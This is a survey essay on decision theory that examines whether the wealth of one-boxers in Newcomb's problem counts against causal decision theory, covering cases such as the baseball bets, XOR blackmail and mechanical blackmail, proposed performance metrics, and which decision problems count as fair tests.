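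In *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, Ahmed argues that the causal reply also creates a problem outside decision theory. Harry Frankfurt imagined a man who does something of his own accord, unaware that a bystander would have forced him to do it if he had been about to refuse. Philosophers who use the example usually say that the man had no opportunity to do otherwise. But suppose the bystander left him alone because he had forecast that no force would be needed. If we hold that forecast fixed, as two-boxers hold the prediction fixed when they say that the million was never available to them, the man could have refused. Anyone who gives the causal reply must therefore say that he had an opportunity to do otherwise. Causal theorists could accept this, but it would commit them to a position on free will.

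Adam Bales thinks that the exchange can only end in deadlock. He proposes a condition that both sides could accept: we can judge the rationality of people's choices by comparing their winnings only if their circumstances are alike in everything except the choices and whatever the choices make a difference to. But "make a difference" can be read causally or evidentially. On the causal reading, a choice makes no difference to the contents of the opaque box, so one-boxers and two-boxers differ in a respect they shouldn't, and the comparison is unfair. On the evidential reading, a choice makes a difference to whatever it is evidence about, including the contents of the box, so the comparison is fair. The argument therefore refutes CDT only for someone who has already rejected the causal reading. Lewis called this a standoff, and Terence Horgan, who opposed CDT, called it a stalemate.

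Caspar Hare and Brian Hedden offer a case meant to break the deadlock. A perfect predictor fills three crates, A, B and C, but leaves all of them empty for anyone he expects to take C. They argue that a self-aware follower of CDT will take C and get nothing, while people who take A average $1,000,000. Two-boxers can defend their choice by pointing out that they get more than one-boxers who face the same boxes, but people who take C have no such defense, because all three choices tie when every crate is empty. Bales replies that a tie is enough to restore the deadlock. Someone who takes C from three empty crates could not have done better, and holding her poverty against her again requires rejecting the causal reading.

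### Bets on baseball

Lewis looked for a case in which two-boxers could put the taunt to one-boxers, and concluded that there was none. Arntzenius (2007) proposed one in *No Regrets*. The Yankees and the Red Sox play a long series of games, and the Yankees win 90% of them. Before each game the agent must place one of two bets.

| | Yankees win | Red Sox win |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on the Yankees | +$1 | −$2 |
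| Bet on the Red Sox | −$1 | +$2 |

Before each game, a perfect predictor tells a bettor whether she will win her bet, but not which team will win. If she is going to win, the Red Sox bet brings $2 and the Yankees bet $1. If she is going to lose, the Red Sox bet costs $1 and the Yankees bet $2. An EDT agent therefore bets on the Red Sox every time. Since the Red Sox win only 10% of games, she averages 0.1 × $2 − 0.9 × $1 = −$0.70 a game. A CDT agent reasons that the announcement by itself has no bearing on who will win. She values the Yankees bet at 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $2 = $0.70, places it every time, and averages that amount per game.

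Arntzenius suggests that a rational person should not be able to foresee that she will regret her decisions. He argues that EDT, unlike CDT, violates this rule. Before the series starts, the EDT agent would like to bet on the Yankees throughout, but she can foresee that she won't.

Ahmed and Price objected that the example's predictor forecasts whether bets will win, and that CDT's advantage appears only in the long run. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, also find these features odd. The first objection is weak coming from people who argue from Newcomb's problem, where the predictor is also unusual. The second is better, because EDT never recommends a bet that the agent, at that moment, expects to do worse. As Wells explains, she expects the Red Sox bet to do worse only before she hears the announcement, when EDT does not recommend it. Once she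 has heard it, EDT recommends the Red Sox bet, but by then she expects that bet to do better. She is right, because among people who hear that they will win, those who bet on the Red Sox make $1 more than those who bet on the Yankees, and among people who hear that they will lose, those who bet on the Red Sox lose $1 less.

Wells adds that the CDT agent's 70 cents depend on her having no opinion about how she will bet. If she hears that she will lose and is confident that she will bet on the Yankees, she must infer that the Yankees will lose. CDT favours betting on them only if their chance of winning exceeds 2/3. Once she has heard that she will lose, this requires her to think she is less than 1/3 likely to bet on them. So a CDT agent who knows how she makes decisions cannot expect to bet on the Yankees every time.

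### A game with equal opportunities

Wells accepts that wealth can be evidence of rationality, provided everyone had an equal opportunity to get it. In his simplest example, a fair coin determines whether a box contains a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 invoice. Players can take the box for free or buy it for $3,000, with no extra benefit. Those who take it for free average 0.5 × $6,000 − 0.5 × $4,000 = $1,000. Those who buy it lose $2,000 on average, and the $3,000 difference is due entirely to their own poor choice.

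He then adds a predictor and a light. After the coin lands, the predictor forecasts whether the player will buy the box. The predictor turns the light on if the box contains the cheque and he forecasts that she will take it for free, and off if it contains the invoice and he forecasts that she will buy it. In the other two cases, he tosses a coin to set the light. The player may look at the light for free before she chooses, or pay $2,000 to choose without looking.

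With a perfect predictor, a player who looks can expect the following, given each choice:

| | Light on | Light off |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the box | $3,000 for certain | ⅓ × $3,000 − ⅔ × $7,000 = −$3,667 |
| Take it for free | ⅔ × $6,000 − ⅓ × $4,000 = $2,667 | −$4,000 for certain |

An EDT agent who looks will therefore buy the box whatever she sees. She knows this beforehand, and knows that buyers lose $2,000 on average. So she pays the $2,000 not to look, then takes the box for free, and averages $1,000 − $2,000 = −$1,000. A CDT agent looks, then takes the box for free whatever she sees, because buying it would leave her $3,000 worse off in either case. She averages $1,000. Neither agent's behaviour changes if the predictor is 99% accurate.

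A fair coin determines what is in the box for both agents, so Wells attributes the $2,000 gap to their choices. When the game is fair, he asks evidential theorists, "why ya poor?" They might reply that the EDT agent does worse because she can't commit in advance to looking at the light and taking the box for free. Wells answers that the CDT agent can't commit in advance either, so this can't explain the gap.

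Ahmed (2020), in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere*, replies that Wells has not presented any one decision problem in which followers of EDT end up poorer. He extracts four possible problems from the example and finds that followers of EDT do at least as well as followers of CDT in each. Isaacs and Levinstein, who reject EDT, agree that Wells's comparison fails. The EDT agent knows that she would buy the box if she looked, and the CDT agent knows that she wouldn't, so the two face different problems from the start.

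Weatherson finds this complaint unfair. In Newcomb's problem, too, the CDT agent thinks that her opaque box is empty and the EDT agent thinks that hers is full, so if such differences spoil a comparison, they also spoil the original argument against CDT. An evidential theorist can reply that in Newcomb's problem both agents agree on how likely the million is *given* each choice. In Wells's game they disagree even about conditional probabilities, because declining to pay the fee is worth −$2,000 if the agent will go on to buy and $1,000 if she won't. But this reply treats two people as facing the same choice when their conditional probabilities match, and those are the probabilities EDT tells an agent to use.

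In these cases, the ranking by average reverses when one divides the players into groups. Among players who look at the light, buyers do $333 better than takers whether it is on or off. Takers still do far better overall, because they see the light on three times in four and buyers only once in four. Statisticians call this pattern Simpson's paradox, and it occurs in both Newcomb's problem and the baseball bets.

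| | Over all rounds | With one fact held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | one-boxers ahead, $990,000 to $11,000 | same contents: two-boxers ahead by $1,000 |
| Baseball bets | Yankees bettors ahead, $0.70 to −$0.70 | same announcement: Red Sox bettors ahead by $1 |
| Wells's game, for those who look | takers ahead, $1,000 to −$2,000 | same light: buyers ahead by $333 |

Evidential theorists use the overall averages in Newcomb's problem but the averages within each group in the other two, because the agent knows the announcement and the colour of the light but cannot see into the opaque box. When she can see into it, as in the transparent Newcomb problem, EDT recommends two-boxing even though people who leave the $1,000 behind are richer on average. Gibbard and Harper had already used that case to ask why riches should count against two-boxers in one version and not in the other.

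### Wealth held and wealth created

Equalising people's opportunities is sometimes impossible. Gallow shows this in *Riches and Rationality* through a dialogue between Erica, who one-boxes, and Chloe, who two-boxes. In one of their games, a predictor with 80% accuracy puts $100 behind whichever of two doors he expects the player *not* to open. Chloe wants to ask how Erica would have done if the money had been where Chloe found it. But if we keep the money in place and change the player's choices, the predictor is no longer 80% accurate about her, so we would be comparing a predictable person with an unpredictable one.

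Chloe eventually gives up on equal opportunities and lets each player keep her own run of games, but she measures something else. Someone who inherited a fortune isn't a shrewd investor merely because he is rich, and we want to know how his decisions changed what he had. For a choice between two options, she measures the wealth an act creates by

Σ P(K | A) · [V(A & K) − V(not-A & K)]

where K ranges over the possible states that the agent cannot affect, and V is the money she ends up with. The formula uses EDT's probabilities, but compares the two acts within each state, as causal theorists want. Two-boxing creates $1,000, and one-boxing destroys $1,000. If the predictor is 90% accurate, a one-boxer has an average of $901,000 in front of her and leaves with $900,000. A two-boxer has only $101,000 in front of her, but takes all of it.

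Chloe's proposal works for the doors, because opening either one destroys $60 on average, so she may open whichever she likes. Its result is less appealing in a game with two envelopes. Envelope Y always contains $20. Envelope X contains $100 if a predictor with 90% accuracy expected the player to take Y, and nothing otherwise. People who take X get $10 on average and would have got $20 from Y, so they destroy $10. People who take Y get $20 and would have got $90 on average from X, so they destroy $70. Chloe must therefore recommend X, although people who take it can expect half as much money as people who take Y.

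Erica finds this silly. Yudkowsky had warned against defining the winner as someone other than the agent with the most utility. Chloe can reply that an heir who squanders most of a fortune may still be richer than a careful saver. But the analogy assumes that the predictor's money is like an inheritance, which the player has whatever she does, and Erica denies this. She agrees that leaving the $1,000 did not cause the million to be there, but thinks that its being evidence for the million is enough for her to deserve credit. The dialogue ends with neither woman persuaded.

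### Signals and red lights

Gallow's theory supplies Weatherson with an opponent for EDT. In his game, a fair coin lands, and the player sees the result but a demon does not. The player says "Up" or "Down", and the demon then guesses how the coin landed. He is an almost perfect predictor of the player's strategy, and he tosses a coin of his own if her answer gives him no information or surprises him. Her payoffs, in units of utility, are:

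| | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, "Up" | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, "Down" | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, "Up" | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, "Down" | 0 | 44 |

On heads, everyone says "Up". On tails, saying "Down" reveals how the coin landed and pays 44 if the demon expected it. Saying "Up" doesn't reveal the coin and pays an average of 34 if the demon expected it. EDT therefore recommends "Down", but "Up" is better by Gallow's measure. If the demon expects "Up" on tails, saying "Up" creates 34 − 22 = 12. If he expects "Down", saying "Down" creates only 44 − 40 = 4. Over the whole game, an EDT agent averages (40 + 44) / 2 = 42. An agent who follows Gallow always says "Up", so the demon can't tell how the coin landed, and the agent averages (40 + 400 + 40 + 28) / 4 = 127.

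Ahmed's complaint about Wells does not apply here, because both players expect to say "Up" on heads and have the same beliefs when the coin lands tails. But Weatherson does not conclude that EDT is false. Some other causal theories give the same answer as EDT on tails, and followers of Gallow's theory still do worse in Newcomb's problem. Weatherson wants to discredit this type of argument altogether. If we replace the 400 with *x*, a follower of Gallow averages (108 + *x*) / 4, which is more than 42 only when *x* is more than 60. Which theory makes people richer therefore depends on a payoff that is available only on heads, where the theories agree, and is irrelevant to the one choice on which they differ.

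Isaacs and Levinstein want to refute EDT with a case that involves no predictor. John's captors toss a fair coin in private. If it lands tails they will torture him, and if it lands heads they will let him go. First they show him a light in each of two rounds. The light is red with probability 0.9 after tails and 0.1 after heads, and otherwise green. Whenever he sees red, he may pay $1 to rig the device so that any later light will also be red. His captors then wipe his memory of the round. John is certain that he always makes the same decision on seeing red. The calculation below uses a version in which one light is dim and the other bright, in random order, so he never has the same experience twice.

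John sees a dim red light. Given that he doesn't pay, the chance that he faces torture is 0.9. If he pays, he sees a dim red light either if both lights are red, or if only the second is red and it happens to be the dim one. After tails, these have probabilities 0.9 and 0.09 × ½ = 0.045, which sum to 0.945. After heads, they have probabilities 0.1 and 0.045, which sum to 0.145. The chance of torture given that he pays is therefore 0.945 / (0.945 + 0.145) ≈ 0.867. This is lower than 0.9, and a dollar is trivial compared with torture, so EDT recommends paying.

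But paying does not protect John. His captors torture half of the people who pay and half of those who don't. Payers see more red lights, which makes each one less alarming. Lewis objected that EDT commends "the ostrich as rational", and Isaacs and Levinstein think this case supports his objection better than Newcomb's problem did. Neither CDT nor FDT recommends paying. Isaacs and Levinstein also use Ahmed and Price's argument against EDT, since everyone can see that non-payers do better on average.

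An evidential theorist could answer as in the baseball case, by counting only people in John's position. Among those who see a dim red light, payers face torture slightly less often. That answer is much less convincing here, because John's paying helps determine who sees a dim red light. This seems to be the most damaging case against EDT in this debate, but the damage comes from how foolish the payment looks, not from any neutral way of counting money.

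### Who counts as facing the same choice?

Causal theorists accept Ahmed and Price's claim about which choice does better on average. They reject the argument's final step, that the choice that foreseeably does better on average is the rational one. When Arntzenius and Wells use the argument against EDT, defenders of EDT reject an earlier premise, that followers of CDT are richer than followers of EDT who face the same choice.

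Schwarz, in *Why ain'cha rich?*, a discussion of Ahmed's 2014 book, traces both moves to a disagreement about when two people face the same choice. Ahmed thinks they do if they have the same information when they choose. Schwarz requires that everything relevant outside their control be the same, including the contents of the opaque box. One-boxers do better by Ahmed's standard, and two-boxers do better by Schwarz's. Schwarz admits he can't defend his standard without begging the question, and says Ahmed can't defend his either. He concludes that "why ain'cha rich?" arguments always beg the question.

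This is right about anyone who wants to use the averages to establish a theory, but it is a little unfair to someone who only wants to resist the argument. Without assuming CDT, a two-boxer can point out that evidential theorists disregard the overall averages in the baseball and transparent-box cases, and can ask what principle justifies the exception. The principle is that one should go by what an agent can expect given her evidence and her choice. Anyone who accepts it is already an evidential theorist, so the wealth of one-boxers gives EDT no independent support. The two-boxer does need CDT to make the further claim that one-boxers chose badly.

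Weatherson leaves open whether the argument might serve a theory like FDT. Someone who grades whole policies can at least use it consistently, because she goes by the overall average in every row of the table and in the transparent problem. But she has to defend the assumption that a person who can see $1,000,000 in one box and $1,000 in the other should care about an average that includes people who saw an empty box.

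## Is there a neutral measure of how well a decision theory performs?

A performance metric is a stated rule for scoring decision theories by the outcomes of those who follow them. If defenders of rival theories agreed on a metric, they could calculate which theory wins. Caspar Oesterheld's *The lack of performance metrics for CDT versus EDT, etc.* argues that there is no agreed metric even for a single problem, and that settling on one is probably just as hard as settling on a theory. He calls the task "decision theory-complete", loosely borrowing a computer science term for problems so hard that a method for solving one would solve a whole class of others. He argues that plausible metrics and plausible theories are easy to match up, so anyone who proposes a metric has more or less picked a theory already.

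### A letter about termites

The XOR blackmail problem makes the matching easy to see. A homeowner has a 1% chance of a termite infestation that would cost her $1,000,000. A blackmailer knows whether she has termites and can predict perfectly whether she would pay him. He sends her a letter demanding $1,000 only if exactly one of two statements is true (an "exclusive or", or XOR): she has termites, or she will pay when she gets the letter. She knows all this, and the letter arrives.

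Someone who gets the letter has termites if she is going to refuse to pay, and has none if she is going to pay. Among people who get the letter, payers therefore lose $1,000 and refusers lose $1,000,000. A metric that averages losses over recipients favours paying, and so does EDT, which uses the same two numbers.

Now imagine two towns of 100,000 houses, one full of payers and the other full of refusers. Each town has 1,000 infested houses. In the payers' town the blackmailer writes to the 99,000 sound houses and collects $1,000 from every one, while the owners of the infested houses hear nothing and lose $1,000,000 each. The average loss is

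0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990.

In the refusers' town he writes only to the 1,000 infested houses and collects nothing. The average loss per house is 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000. Both towns have the same number of infested houses, but the payers are $990 a house poorer, so a metric that averages over everyone ranks refusing above paying. FDT also recommends refusing, because the output of the owner's algorithm also affects whether the letter comes. CDT recommends refusing too, but because she either has termites or doesn't, and refusing saves her $1,000 in both cases.

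Critics of EDT often treat refusing as the obvious answer, and comparing the two towns is a good argument for it. But anyone who makes that argument has already decided to count people who never got a letter. An evidential theorist can ask why the owner, who did get one, should care about them.

Counting everyone, including people who never get to play, can also reverse which choice does better in Newcomb's problem. Suppose that the predictor is perfect but the organiser, to save money, invites every two-boxer and only one in 10,000 one-boxers. Among players, one-boxers get $1,000,000 and two-boxers get $1,000. Averaged over everyone, one-boxers get $100 and two-boxers still get $1,000.

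In the standard versions of the two problems, the metrics and theories match like this:

| What the metric compares | Newcomb's problem | XOR blackmail | Theory with the same verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the agent's situation who chose differently | one box | pay | EDT |
| One person's options, holding fixed whatever her choice does not cause | both boxes | refuse | CDT |
| Everyone who might meet the problem, under one policy and then another | one box | refuse | FDT |

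### Greene's experiments

Greene hopes to make progress by treating decision theory as an experimental science. He compares inventing a theory to engineering and testing it to science, and thinks a theory should be judged by how well it works, whatever axioms it rests on. He takes the idea from the economist Thomas Schelling, who asked people to say "heads" or "tails", with a prize if a partner in another room said the same. Standard game theory supported only picking at random, which wins half the time. A large majority of people say "heads" and do much better. Schelling concluded that the rational rule is the one that works best, whatever the reasoning behind it.

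An experimenter changes one thing, the independent variable, and observes the effect on another while controlling for everything else. A pharmacist can test a drug's effect on a disease this way. Decision theorists run their experiments in imagination and deduce the results from the description of the problem.

One obstacle is that most decision theorists think rational choice depends on what the agent believes, whereas an experiment's results depend on what is actually true. Nozick's original story says only that the agent has enormous confidence in the predictor. That confidence might be misplaced, so we can't infer from it how much money anyone takes home. Greene's solution, which he calls an idealised experimental resolution, is to describe a situation in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and work out the average results over many imagined runs. If she is 99% confident in each forecast,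 the predictor in the experiment is right 99% of the time. The agent also has unlimited time and brainpower, and nobody may reward her merely for holding a particular theory.

The experimenter still has to choose what to vary. If she varies the act and controls for the contents of the box, two-boxing earns $1,000 more in both the ordinary and the transparent Newcomb problems. If she instead varies the theory people follow, before the predictor examines them, those who follow a one-boxing theory end up far richer in both. Greene also describes an experiment for evidential theorists, which leaves the forecast uncontrolled and records what one-boxers and two-boxers receive. This experiment favours one-boxing in the ordinary problem and two-boxing in the transparent one. It measures a correlation, not an effect, but he doubts this will trouble people who already think causation is irrelevant.

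Varying the act and varying the theory can also give the same answer. In the smoking lesion problem, neither affects the lesion, so both experiments favour smoking. Greene thinks this explains why smoking is rational, whereas other approaches rely on its being the intuitive answer.

Sometimes only the experiment that tests theories is easy to set up. In a problem called Death in Damascus, a traveller believes that Death has forecast whether he will be in Damascus or Aleppo and is waiting for him there. The more he leans towards Damascus, the better Aleppo looks, so his beliefs never settle on the fixed chances needed to test acts. When we test theories instead, nearly everyone dies whichever theory he follows if Death is almost never wrong, so no theory does much better than the others. In Ahmed's version, the traveller can pay $1 to let a coin decide, and Death cannot predict the coin. Half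 of those who pay survive, so a theory that recommends paying does much better. Whether the *act* of paying does any good is less clear, as Greene admits, because going to Aleppo after a coin toss has the same consequences as simply going there, apart from the lost dollar.

These experiments clarify the dispute but don't settle it. Greene himself says that, for someone who thinks causally, the disagreement over Newcomb's problem is about which independent variable to use. His preference among theories rests on the thought that it seems odd for rationality to be a hindrance. He thinks that once we remove differences in ability, belief and luck, the people who do best should be the most rational. A two-boxer can answer that the contents of the opaque box are a matter of luck as far as her choice is concerned, so a fair experimenter would have removed that difference too.

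Varying the theory doesn't always give FDT's answer either. If the predictor made his forecast before the agent was born, giving her a new theory won't change it. Greene says that such an experiment tests whatever produced the agent, not how rationally she decides. FDT would still recommend one-boxing if the forecast came from a good enough model of her algorithm. Similarly, in the twin prisoner's dilemma, if an experimenter gives one prisoner a theory that recommends defecting and leaves the other's theory unchanged, the defector gains $1,000, yet FDT recommends cooperating.

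To rank whole theories, we also have to specify a mix of problems. Suppose we compare EDT with CDT by varying the theory. In Newcomb's problem with a 99% accurate predictor, EDT is ahead by $979,000. In XOR blackmail, CDT is ahead by $990 for each homeowner who might get a letter. CDT wins overall only if there are more than about 989 such homeowners for every person who meets Newcomb's predictor. Nobody knows what the true ratio would be, and it is hard to see why it should affect what is rational. Greene suspects that no theory does best in every appropriate experiment, and says only that a theory is a better guide the more it outperforms others in the experiments under study.

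### Making everyone follow the same theory

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that philosophers say that one theory "gets it right" without defining what it is for a theory to perform well. He proposes to judge theories as a policy-maker would. If a government could use education or regulation to change how people decide, which theory should it promote? His metric is

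E(U(d)),

the average utility in a population if someone made everybody in it follow theory *d*.

He calculates it with structural equation models, a standard tool in causal statistics. Each variable in such a model depends on its causes and on its own chance factor, and an agent is a full set of values for the chance factors. The variables include the theory a person follows, her beliefs, her act and her utility. The policy-maker assigns everyone the same theory, and the equations give the effects on the other variables.

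Without further assumptions, any theory might perform best, for instance because people find it easier to form accurate beliefs under that theory than under another. Sjölander therefore assumes that the followers of each theory have correct beliefs about whatever that theory tells them to maximise, though not about everything else. He also assumes that a theory affects people's utility only through their acts. This second assumption would be false if, say, following CDT made people so introspective that they became unhappy.

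His first theorem is that, if the beliefs are correct, all followers of EDT choose the same act as one another, and so do all followers of CDT. This is because he defines both theories by averages over the whole population, which are the same for everyone. In his second theorem, he uses both assumptions to prove that CDT does at least as well as any theory that has everyone choose the same act, and therefore at least as well as EDT.

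The proof is short. If theories affect utility only through acts, then making everyone follow a theory that recommends act *a* produces E(U(*a*)), the average utility if everyone did *a*. CDT, as he defines it, recommends the act with the largest E(U(*a*)). The second assumption therefore makes his metric for theories the same quantity that CDT maximises, so CDT was almost certain to score best. This is the sort of match between metric and theory that Oesterheld described.

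The third theorem concerns a new theory, "personal decision theory", under which each agent maximises her own expected utility instead of the population's average. Under both assumptions, it does at least as well as every other theory. Suppose that 60% of people would be better off smoking and 40% would be better off not smoking. Under CDT everyone smokes, whereas under personal decision theory each person does what is better for her. But here correct beliefs mean that each person knows exactly how every act would turn out for her, so it is unsurprising that she chooses well. Sjölander also suspects that some authors had this personal reading in mind when they wrote about CDT, in which case the theorem shows less about the old dispute than it seems to.

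In Newcomb's problem he drops the second assumption. A predictor may notice eye movements, body language or brain activity that depend on the theory a person follows, so the theory can affect her winnings through the forecast as well as through her act. Let *x* be the small prize and *z* the large one, and let P(*d*) be the chance that the predictor forecasts two-boxing when everyone follows theory *d*. If the followers of CDT take both boxes and the followers of EDT take one, then

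E(U(CDT)) = *x* + *z* × (1 − P(CDT))

E(U(EDT)) = *z* × (1 − P(EDT))

Write Δ for P(CDT) − P(EDT), the causal effect of the theory on the forecast. CDT does better than EDT if and only if

Δ < *x*/*z*.

With prizes of $1,000 and $1,000,000, the threshold is 0.001, or a tenth of a percentage point. If the predictor stays 99% accurate whichever theory the government imposes, Δ is 0.98, and EDT earns $990,000 on average while CDT earns $11,000. If the predictor uses only traits that the theory doesn't change, such as age and sex, Δ is zero and CDT earns $1,000 more than EDT.

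This result is useful because it replaces the vague question of whether the predictor is "reliable" with the precise question of what he responds to. But where CDT wins, it may win only because Sjölander's followers of EDT use averages for the whole population. Suppose the predictor goes only by education, having noticed that graduates tend to take both boxes. Sjölander's followers of EDT may still take one box, but an evidential theorist who knows whether she is a graduate would take both, like the Scottish and English players who knew their own nationality.

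Sjölander also finds that a theory that leaves the choice partly to chance can earn more than both EDT and CDT. Suppose the predictor knows people's tendencies perfectly, forecasts whichever choice is more likely, and forecasts one-boxing in a tie. A theory that tells everyone to toss a fair coin then earns $1,000,500 on average, which is $1,000,000 plus half of $1,000. EDT earns $1,000,000 and CDT earns $1,000. A policy-maker should prefer the coin, but few people on either side would conclude from this that tossing one is rational.

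Sjölander's metric is neutral in that it applies one standard to every theory, whatever its followers think they are maximising. But it ranks theories by what would happen if someone imposed them, which is how CDT ranks options. An evidential policy-maker might instead use E(U | D = *d*), the average utility of people who already follow theory *d*. The two measures could differ if, for example, rich parents tended to raise evidential theorists, because followers of EDT would then be richer than other people even if the theory had done nothing for them. Most people would side with Sjölander in that case, but they would be using a causal standard to choose between theories, which an evidential theorist could fairly question.

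Imposing a theory on everyone also matters when people's choices affect one another. Sjölander leaves such cases to future work, but in the twin prisoner's dilemma, each prisoner ends up far richer if everyone follows a theory that recommends cooperating. The same is true of two strangers with nothing in common. A causal theorist can agree that a government has good reason to want cooperative citizens and still say that each prisoner would do better to defect.

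### Four things "winning" could mean

Appeals to results extend beyond the dispute over Newcomb's problem. In *Winning isn't enough*, Jesse Clifton and Anthony DiGiovanni examine the idea that we should adopt whichever norms of rationality "win". They are mainly interested in how to form beliefs about the distant future, but they intend their argument to cover decision theories too. They consider four things that winning might mean and argue that none gives much guidance.

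Performing well might mean avoiding dominated strategies, which are certain to leave a person worse off than some alternative. Many arguments for having precise probabilities and maximising expected utility rely on this standard. Clifton and DiGiovanni reply that these arguments show only that a person should act *as if* she had some set of starting probabilities, not which ones she should have or that she must calculate with them. Someone with only vague probabilities can also avoid sure losses if she chooses her plans carefully.

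Winning might instead mean doing well in the long run. Someone who tries various strategies and keeps the most successful will, under certain conditions, come close to the best possible results. But she needs to see how each attempt turned out and be able to try again, so this method doesn't help with a decision whose results she will never observe or a mistake she can't undo.

A third possibility is to do what has worked before. Clifton and DiGiovanni object that a track record is evidence only if whatever produced the earlier successes is still at work. Gut feeling may be a good guide to people's characters but a bad one to the stock market. To tell which past cases are relevant, we need beliefs about why a method worked, and we can't justify all of those beliefs by track records without circular reasoning.

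Track records are not neutral between decision theories either. Oesterheld (2018), in *Doing what has worked well in the past leads to evidential decision theory*, shows that an agent who learns to choose what has worked well in the past ends up following EDT, a result he describes as trivial to prove. Suppose an agent plays Newcomb's problem many times and notes what she receives after each choice. She will average about $990,000 when she takes one box and $11,000 when she takes both, so she will learn to take one. If she keeps the same kind of notes on blackmail letters, she will record a loss of $1,000 whenever she paid and $1,000,000 whenever she refused, so she will learn to pay. Her notes will never include the letters that a refuser would not have received.

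Finally, winning might mean giving the answers that already seem right. Someone may feel strongly that refusing the blackmailer "wins", and count this against EDT. Clifton and DiGiovanni point out that this is an intuition about what to do, not a measurement of how well anyone does. They conclude that we also need principles we accept because we find them convincing, whether or not they lead to better outcomes. One of their examples is Occam's razor, the principle that simpler hypotheses deserve more weight.

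Some readers replied that nobody holds the view under attack. One said that he knew of no one who thinks avoiding dominated strategies is enough to tell us what to do, and complained that the essay quoted no one who did. His complaint is fair about the first sense of winning, but less fair about the essay as a whole, because people do argue for decision theories by their winnings. Yudkowsky and Soares say that FDT achieves more utility than CDT in Newcomb's problem and more than EDT in the smoking lesion problem. But in the smoking lesion problem, smokers get cancer more often, so they do worse on average than abstainers. FDT comes out ahead in both problems only if, when we change the agent's choice, we hold the lesion fixed but let the forecast in Newcomb's problem change too. FDT itself is a consistent rule that does both, because it changes the output of the agent's algorithm and whatever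 depends on it.

*Decision Theory Anti-realism* goes further and argues that there is no well-defined fact about which decision theory is better. It compares the dispute to an argument over the best programming language. Programmers can still often agree on the best language for a particular job, and a causal theorist and an evidential theorist can likewise agree that a town of refusers will lose less money to the blackmailer. But that agreement doesn't settle whether a homeowner who is already holding the letter should pay.

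Even an agreed metric might not show that one theory is best. Skalse (2021), in *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses*, gives a method for constructing a problem case against any decision theory, which could be taken to show that every theory does worse than some rival in some case. One response is to deny that followers of the theory and followers of its rival face equivalent problems in such a case. But as Skalse notes, an account of equivalence that blocked this method would also change how we compare theories in familiar cases, including Newcomb's problem, where two-boxers have long complained that one-boxers were offered better boxes.

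## Which decision problems are fair tests?

If a judge fines everyone who uses CDT $1,000, whatever they have done, and fines nobody else, followers of EDT and FDT end up $1,000 richer than followers of CDT. This is no evidence that CDT gives bad advice, because nothing a follower of CDT could do in the courtroom would prevent the fine. Another judge could fine people who use EDT instead. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that one can build such a case against any theory, including their own, so no theory beats all the others in every possible problem.

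Anyone who wants to compare decision theories by their results has to say which problems count. Roughly, a problem is fair if its payoffs depend on what agents do or would do, not on which theory leads them to do it. One-boxers need a definition that excludes a judge who rewards or punishes agents for their theory, but still includes Newcomb's problem.

### Rewarding what people do

The strictest definition would admit only what Yudkowsky calls action-determined problems, in which nothing about the agent affects her payoff except her act. The judge problem doesn't qualify, because two people who behave identically in court can leave with different sums. But Newcomb's problem doesn't qualify either. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, one person who takes only the opaque box may get $1,000,000 while another gets nothing, because the predictor misjudged her. In the transparent version,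 someone who finds the box empty does so because of what the predictor thought she would do if it were full.

Yudkowsky therefore relies on a wider class, decision-determined problems, in which the payoff may also depend on what others predict the agent will do. People constantly respond to one another's expected behaviour, so there is a reason to widen the class even if a causal theorist suspects that Yudkowsky did so just to include Newcomb's problem. A bank that lends only to people it expects to repay, for example, is responding to what it thinks they will do, which is not how the judge treats followers of CDT.

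A blackmail case is a harder test for the wider class. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014) describes a researcher who demands $100 million from an AI system that trades shares, and threatens it with a virus that would cost each of them at least $150 million. Yudkowsky and Soares adapted this into "mechanical blackmail", in which a blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and the agent. She also has a program that would publish it, at a cost of $1,000,000 to each. Once the program is running, only a $1,000 payment from the agent can stop it. She predicts the agent perfectly, and starts the program only if she predicts that he will pay.

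Followers of CDT and EDT pay the blackmailer, because the program is already running by the time they hear from her, and paying $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. She foresees this and targets them. A follower of FDT would refuse to pay, so she leaves him alone.

The predictor need not be perfect. Suppose that she always recognises payers but mistakes a refuser for a payer with probability *e*. A payer loses $1,000, and a refuser loses *e* × $1,000,000 on average, so FDT recommends refusing whenever *e* is below 0.1%. At 0.09%, refusing costs $900 on average. The follower of FDT then refuses even with the demand in his hand, though he knows that the blackmailer has misjudged him and that refusing will now cost him $1,000,000. At 0.11%, refusing costs $1,100 on average, and he pays. (Yudkowsky and Soares print 0.011%, apparently a slip, since at that rate refusing would cost only $110.)

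Mechanical blackmail is decision-determined only if we count choices that the agent never gets to make. An agent who would refuse does well because of how he would respond to a demand that usually doesn't arrive. The same is true of the transparent Newcomb problem. It would be strange to reject these two problems as unfair but accept the original Newcomb problem on the grounds that its forecast concerns a choice the agent actually faces. Hypothetical choices matter in ordinary life too, as when a bank considers how a borrower would behave in a crisis that may never come.

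### Two further definitions

Yudkowsky and Soares call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in the problem at hand. This definition is informal, and they admit nobody has yet made it precise. The first condition is easy to defend. As Greene says, we don't expect a flu treatment to cure patients who wrongly believe they have flu.

The second condition also excludes a mind reader who gives $1,000,000 to anyone she expects would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because she responds to behaviour in a different problem. If we admitted her, we could discredit any choice by inventing a second problem in which somebody punishes people for making it. Newcomb's problem, its transparent version and mechanical blackmail all meet both conditions. Which other problems meet them depends on where one problem ends and the next begins. If a trader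 loses customers because he once broke a contract, we can treat the contract and the lost sales as two problems, or as one long problem in which his conduct fairly cost him money.

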